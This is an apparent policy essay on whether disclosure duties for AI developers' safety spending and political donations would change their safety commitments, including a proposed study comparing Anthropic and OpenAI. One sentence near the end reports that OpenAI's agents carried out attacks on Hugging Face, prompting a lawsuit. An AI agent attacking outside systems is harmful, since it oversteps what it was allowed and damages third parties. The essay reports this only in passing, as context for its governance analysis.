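Much of this information is already public. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX publish accounts, OpenAI's revenue and losses have leaked, and public records list the Brockmans' $25 million donation to Leading the Future's super PAC. But no developer is known to publish a yearly safety budget, and few people can identify the donors behind most of Public First's election money. Some developers publish almost nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, mentions Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. The company was worth $32 billion and had about 320 words on its website.

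Disclosure can improve safety even when the information is already public. Injuries fell at American mines after companies had to include their safety citations, which were already public, in their financial reports.

### Who has power, and what do they want?

The founders and board who control Anthropic can already see its figures, so they would learn nothing from a duty to publish them. The trust that elects four of the seven directors could in principle press for more safety work, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

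Anthropic's largest outside shareholders also have a commercial interest in how much computing power it uses. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. All of these companies sell computing power or help make the chips that provide it, so Anthropic would probably need less of what they sell if it slowed its training for safety reasons.

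The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, warned on 30 October 2026 that the agency would act against companies whose AI disclosures fall short, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026). But his warning was about accuracy. Companies may take enormous financial risks as long as they don't mislead investors about them, as Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) points out. A developer that truthfully reported spending nothing on safety would therefore give the SEC no obvious reason to intervene.

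Disclosure is more likely to change safety commitments through employees and legislators. Greg Brockman's staff seem to have had some influence on his second donation, and American factories cut their emissions most where a stricter law looked likely. The threat of a law is now more credible for AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

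### Can readers judge the figures?

The weakest point in the case for publishing safety spending is that the figures can mislead. An honest developer could report anything from 3.5 to 20 percent of the same budget as safety spending, depending on its definition. Fixed categories would solve that problem, but the figures still wouldn't show how well a developer's safeguards work. For example, one developer might spend 6 percent of its research budget on safety and have safeguards that take outside testers 40 hours to get past, while another spends 12 percent and has safeguards that take them 4 hours. Someone who saw only the spending figures would wrongly conclude that the second developer's safeguards were stronger.

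Supporters can reply that most readers don't need to understand the table if a few experts do, and that even a crude measure is useful for following one company over time. If a developer's safety share falls from 6 percent to 2 percent under the same definitions, somebody should ask why. This argument is convincing for large changes but weaker for comparisons between companies.

Political gifts are easier to interpret. A reader may not know what a $40 million gift achieved, but will understand which company gave it and who received it.

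### Conduct or labels

A developer that looks bad in a table of safety spending can hire more safety researchers, or it can reclassify an existing project as safety work, which costs almost nothing. Charities that reported no fundraising costs and factories that changed how they calculated their pollution show how tempting it is to change the reporting instead of the activity.

However, injuries and river pollution actually fell in cases where outsiders did much of the measuring. Supporters of disclosure therefore need auditors, and some are asking for them. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for every developer of the most advanced models. Nat Purser, the institute's director of US policy, says that oversight gets harder as the models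 get more powerful.

Audits would help less with political money, because a company that doesn't want to be named as a donor can let its executives donate instead, as chief executives did after boycotts.

### Stronger or weaker

In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says transparency gives companies a reason to "race to the top." It could also give them a reason to spend less on safety. If one developer spends 4 percent on safety and another 8 percent, publishing the figures may embarrass the first into spending more, but it may also show the second that it could halve its spending and still match its rival.

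American factories became more like their cleaner competitors, but burning less fuel saves a factory money, while safety research mostly costs money, at least in the short run. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written that they may relax some safeguards if a competitor lacks them, and better information about competitors would make those clauses easier to use.

New disclosure duties could help put into practice a safety commitment that currently has no effect. Anthropic says it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and it can't act on that promise unless it can see what the others are doing. Suppose two developers would each prefer to slow down together but fear being the only one to do so. If neither can see how much computing power the other uses for training, each will assume the other hasn't slowed down and will carry on. If both publish audited figures every two weeks,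 as Dean and Larsen propose, each can slow down a little and check that the other follows.

Whether new disclosure duties strengthen or weaken safety commitments probably depends on what developers publish. Figures on the computers used for training could support joint restraint. But if companies can see each other's safety budgets, that could encourage them to do no more than their rivals.

### The case against new duties

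Opponents of new disclosure duties can accept that the public deserves to know more and still expect the duties to weaken safety commitments, mainly because of lawsuits. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If a developer has promised to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and one test goes wrong, plaintiffs can quote the promise. They can do much less with a statement that the company takes safety seriously. A new compulsory document would give the developer's lawyers another reason to replace specific promises with general statements.

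Investors may also object to the cost of safety. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September 2026 after the heads of several developers called for slower progress, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over the work of improving AI. Shareholders who believe this have a reason to want researchers and chips moved out of safety work, and a disclosure table would show them how many are assigned to it.

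The evidence on investors is mixed, though. Two months after the September fall, Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, even though its chief executive had led the call for a slowdown and its prospectus warned of existential risks. Investors may not mind expensive caution, or they may not have expected much of it from Anthropic.

Opponents also argue that a disclosure duty would miss some companies. If it covers only listed companies, developers have another reason to stay private, and many small American companies left a market when regulators made them report. Lawmakers can avoid this by basing the duty on research spending. Foreign rivals such as DeepSeek are harder to reach, so American developers could reveal their plans to a competitor that discloses nothing. Leaving out sensitive technical details would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it.

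The best reply to the argument about lawsuits is that a short list of promises the company keeps may be more useful than a long list that includes many it breaks. Suppose a developer makes 20 promises and keeps 8, but outsiders can't tell in advance which ones. A promise picked at random then has a 60 percent chance of being broken. If liability makes the company cut the list to the 8 it will keep, its conduct stays the same and the public knows what to expect.

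However, a company has most reason to drop the promises that would burden it most, and these may be the ones that protect people. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause was probably its most valuable commitment, and withdrawing it made the company's list of commitments more accurate but less useful. Critics can also use a broken promise against a company. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power hurt OpenAI partly because the company had publicly promised 20 percent.

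The lawsuit argument is a strong reason to expect disclosure duties to change how developers word their safety commitments, but a much weaker reason to expect changes in what they do, since a developer can delete a sentence about testing without cutting its testing staff.

### Four possible duties

The table gives predictions for four designs. Wording is how firmly a developer states its safety commitments, substance is what it commits to do, and keeping is whether it does what it committed to. High confidence means about a four in five chance of being right, moderate means about three in five, and low means little better than a guess.

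| Design | Wording | Substance | Keeping | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audited accounts for every large developer, listed or not | Slightly more hedged | Almost unchanged | Slightly better for promises that cost money | High on substance, low on keeping |
| Standard safety-spending table, with an audit | More precise about resources | Slightly stronger | Better for promises about resources | Moderate |
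| Yearly statement of political giving beside policy positions | More cautious about policy, otherwise unchanged | Almost unchanged | Gifts match public positions more often | Moderate |
| Cap on giving | Unchanged | Unchanged at first, perhaps stronger if stricter laws follow | Unchanged | High on the direct effect, low on later laws |

### Accounts for every large developer

Compulsory accounts would reveal more about OpenAI than about any other developer. Readers could see whether it was running short of cash, and a company short of cash is more likely to cut work that brings in no revenue. They could not see safety work separately, because ordinary accounts combine all research, which is why the predicted effect on safety commitments is so small. The accounts would mainly provide the audited total needed to calculate safety's share of spending.

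Democratic senators Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks and Republican senators John Kennedy and Mike Rounds introduced a narrower proposal, the AUDIT AI Act, on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed. It would require listed companies outside finance to identify the joint ventures, leases and guarantees that pay for their AI infrastructure, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026). The bill therefore wouldn't apply to OpenAI until the company lists.

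One part of the bill could directly affect safety commitments. According to *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026), a company would have to disclose whether it had an AI governance policy and a board committee devoted only to AI, explain itself if it had neither, and publish any policy it had. A developer with a detailed internal policy might then shorten it before publication. The SEC would also have to study how companies account for AI research, which could be a first step toward accounting for safety research separately.

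Robert Jackson, who petitioned the SEC in 2011 for a rule on corporate political spending, has endorsed the bill. The bill had no number when Warner released it, and he hopes to advance it after Congress deals with AI safety legislation.

### A safety-spending table

Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, has made the proposal closest to a spending table. His Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the amounts publicly and let independent verifiers check them, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). He announced it in October 2026, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

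Reporting and verification seem more promising than a required minimum share of spending on safety. A minimum share would reward expensive work, as it did for health insurers. Companies already spending more than the minimum could also cut back to it.

A disclosure duty could have settled the dispute over whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. The company would have had to report each year, in a table, how much the team received, and team members could have compared the figure with what they saw. OpenAI might have responded by delivering the computing power or by never making the promise. Either would have been better for researchers deciding whether to join the team. The prospect of such checks is the main reason to expect developers to keep more of their promises about resources, even if they make fewer.

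### A yearly statement of political giving

A yearly statement would show, on one page, the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future beside OpenAI's position that no outside group speaks for it. It would also list Dario Amodei's gift separately from Anthropic's, along with the AI bills each company said it supported.

The statement should also include what the funded groups did with the money. The groups would have to report this to the company, or the company would have to make reporting a condition of the gift. The law would probably also have to require only plain facts, such as which side the company took on each bill, because courts are more willing to let Congress require disclosure of facts than of opinions.

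A developer whose political donations contradict its public position can change either one. Changing the position is easier, so some developers would probably say less about legislation. Others would face the kind of pressure from employees that Brockman described. Neither response would do much to change the developer's safety framework, which deals with models and tests.

Congress is not known to be considering a bill specifically on AI developers' political gifts, but the DISCLOSE Act would cover many of the non-profits involved if it passed. Shareholders could ask companies to disclose these gifts, but people who bought Anthropic shares at the listing will have to wait, because SEC rules adopted in 2020 require even large shareholders to hold shares for a year before submitting a proposal. At Alphabet and Meta, shareholders have voted on proposals for AI reports on subjects such as misinformation,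 but the founders have enough votes to defeat such proposals.

### A cap on giving

A federal cap on gifts to super PACs would give developers no immediate reason to rewrite their safety frameworks. This prediction is partly hypothetical, because courts would strike down such a cap unless the Supreme Court reversed its position.

A cap on AI money in elections could have a slower but larger effect. With less industry money in elections, Congress might pass a stricter safety law that requires developers to promise more. But Public First also spends AI money, in favor of stronger safeguards, and a cap would restrict both sides, so it is hard to predict whether it would make the law stricter.

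### What else legislators have proposed

Most of the AI bills that Congress was considering in 2026 deal with models rather than money. None had become law by early December.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would make developers publish a report on each major new model's abilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The bill would also create licensed verifiers, and *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that government auditors would check every year whether these verifiers were still independent of the companies they inspect. Coverage depends on research spending, according to a congressional supporter's statement published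 by Capitol Releases, so staying private would not exempt a developer.

Anthropic has also written a federal bill, which is still an early, private draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the company's underlying framework covers developers of very large models if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators. The bill would also override some state laws, so its effect on safety would depend partly on which ones it overrode.

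Three other proposals concentrate on disclosure.

- Donald Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would make the largest models' developers publish training data sources, safety test results and known risks. It went to a House committee in March 2026, according to LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026).
- Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford announced a bipartisan transparency bill in September. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it, as Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports.
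- Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Anthropic already publishes some of this voluntarily.

Some legislators want to regulate developers' conduct directly. In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported. Such a duty of care would work even if no investor or voter read the developers' disclosures. Lawmakers would still have to decide what "reasonable" means, and Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules.

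### Testing the prediction

Anthropic took on new disclosure duties and new liability when it listed, while OpenAI remained private. Researchers could partly test whether such duties change safety commitments by comparing how each company's commitments changed.

Researchers would first collect everything both companies published about safety from 2023 on, including old versions, and split it into separate promises. Two people who couldn't see the company's name or the date would then code the features of each promise.

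- Does the company write "will," "aims to" or "may"?
- Does the promise depend on what competitors do?
- Is there an event or deadline that would show a breach?
- Does anyone outside the company check?
- Has the company kept it, broken it, withdrawn it openly or stopped mentioning it?

Amodei's message on the day of the listing shows why one of these features isn't enough. He wrote that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also promised not to bend to business or political pressure. This is firmer than the prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as refusing to slow down unilaterally. But Anthropic decides when it is confident, so no outside event would prove a breach. The message was also separate from the prospectus,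 where a misleading promise carries the most legal risk. Someone coding only verbs and conditions would miss both weaknesses and conclude that listing had strengthened the commitment.

Judging whether Anthropic keeps its promises will take longer. It has promised a risk report every three to six months, so it should publish two to four in the year after the listing. If disclosure helps, Anthropic should keep more of its promises than OpenAI, and make more promises that outsiders can check. If the opponents are right, Anthropic should make fewer and vaguer promises.

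Suppose 40 percent of Anthropic's promises were checkable before the listing and 30 percent afterwards, while OpenAI's share fell from 35 to 30 percent. The estimated effect of listing would be a fall of 5 percentage points, which is Anthropic's 10-point fall minus OpenAI's 5-point fall. With 100 promises, that is five sentences, so one lawyer's edits could produce the whole effect.

The small number of companies is the most serious problem. If listing had no effect, Anthropic would still show the larger fall about half the time. Among seven developers, it would show the largest fall by chance about 14 percent of the time. Researchers usually want that chance to be 5 percent or less, which would take at least 20 developers.

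The cutoff between "before" and "after" is also unclear. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, submitted its draft prospectus by June and listed in November. If its lawyers were already preparing for the listing in February, counting that month as "before" would hide part of the effect. If they weren't, counting it as "after" would attribute to the listing a change that Anthropic explained by competition. Researchers should calculate the result both ways.

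OpenAI is a poor comparison for the same reason, since it sent the SEC its own draft prospectus in June. Its agents also carried out attacks in July on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over them, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. OpenAI's lawyers therefore had reasons unrelated to a listing to edit its promises.

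The summer's security incidents made stronger safeguards more urgent for every developer. California's SB 53 already required developers to publish frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same requirement in other states' bills and abroad. California's governor has since recommended emergency shutdown powers and limits on the computing power companies use for AI that does AI research. A developer expecting such rules might strengthen its commitments in advance, whether or not it was publicly traded.

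OpenAI's listing would improve the test, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI's parent would then have listed at three different times. If each company's wording changed in the months around its own listing while the others' stayed the same, a shared cause such as a new law would be a less likely explanation. Researchers should publish their coding rules before OpenAI's prospectus appears, so that they can't choose them after seeing the results.
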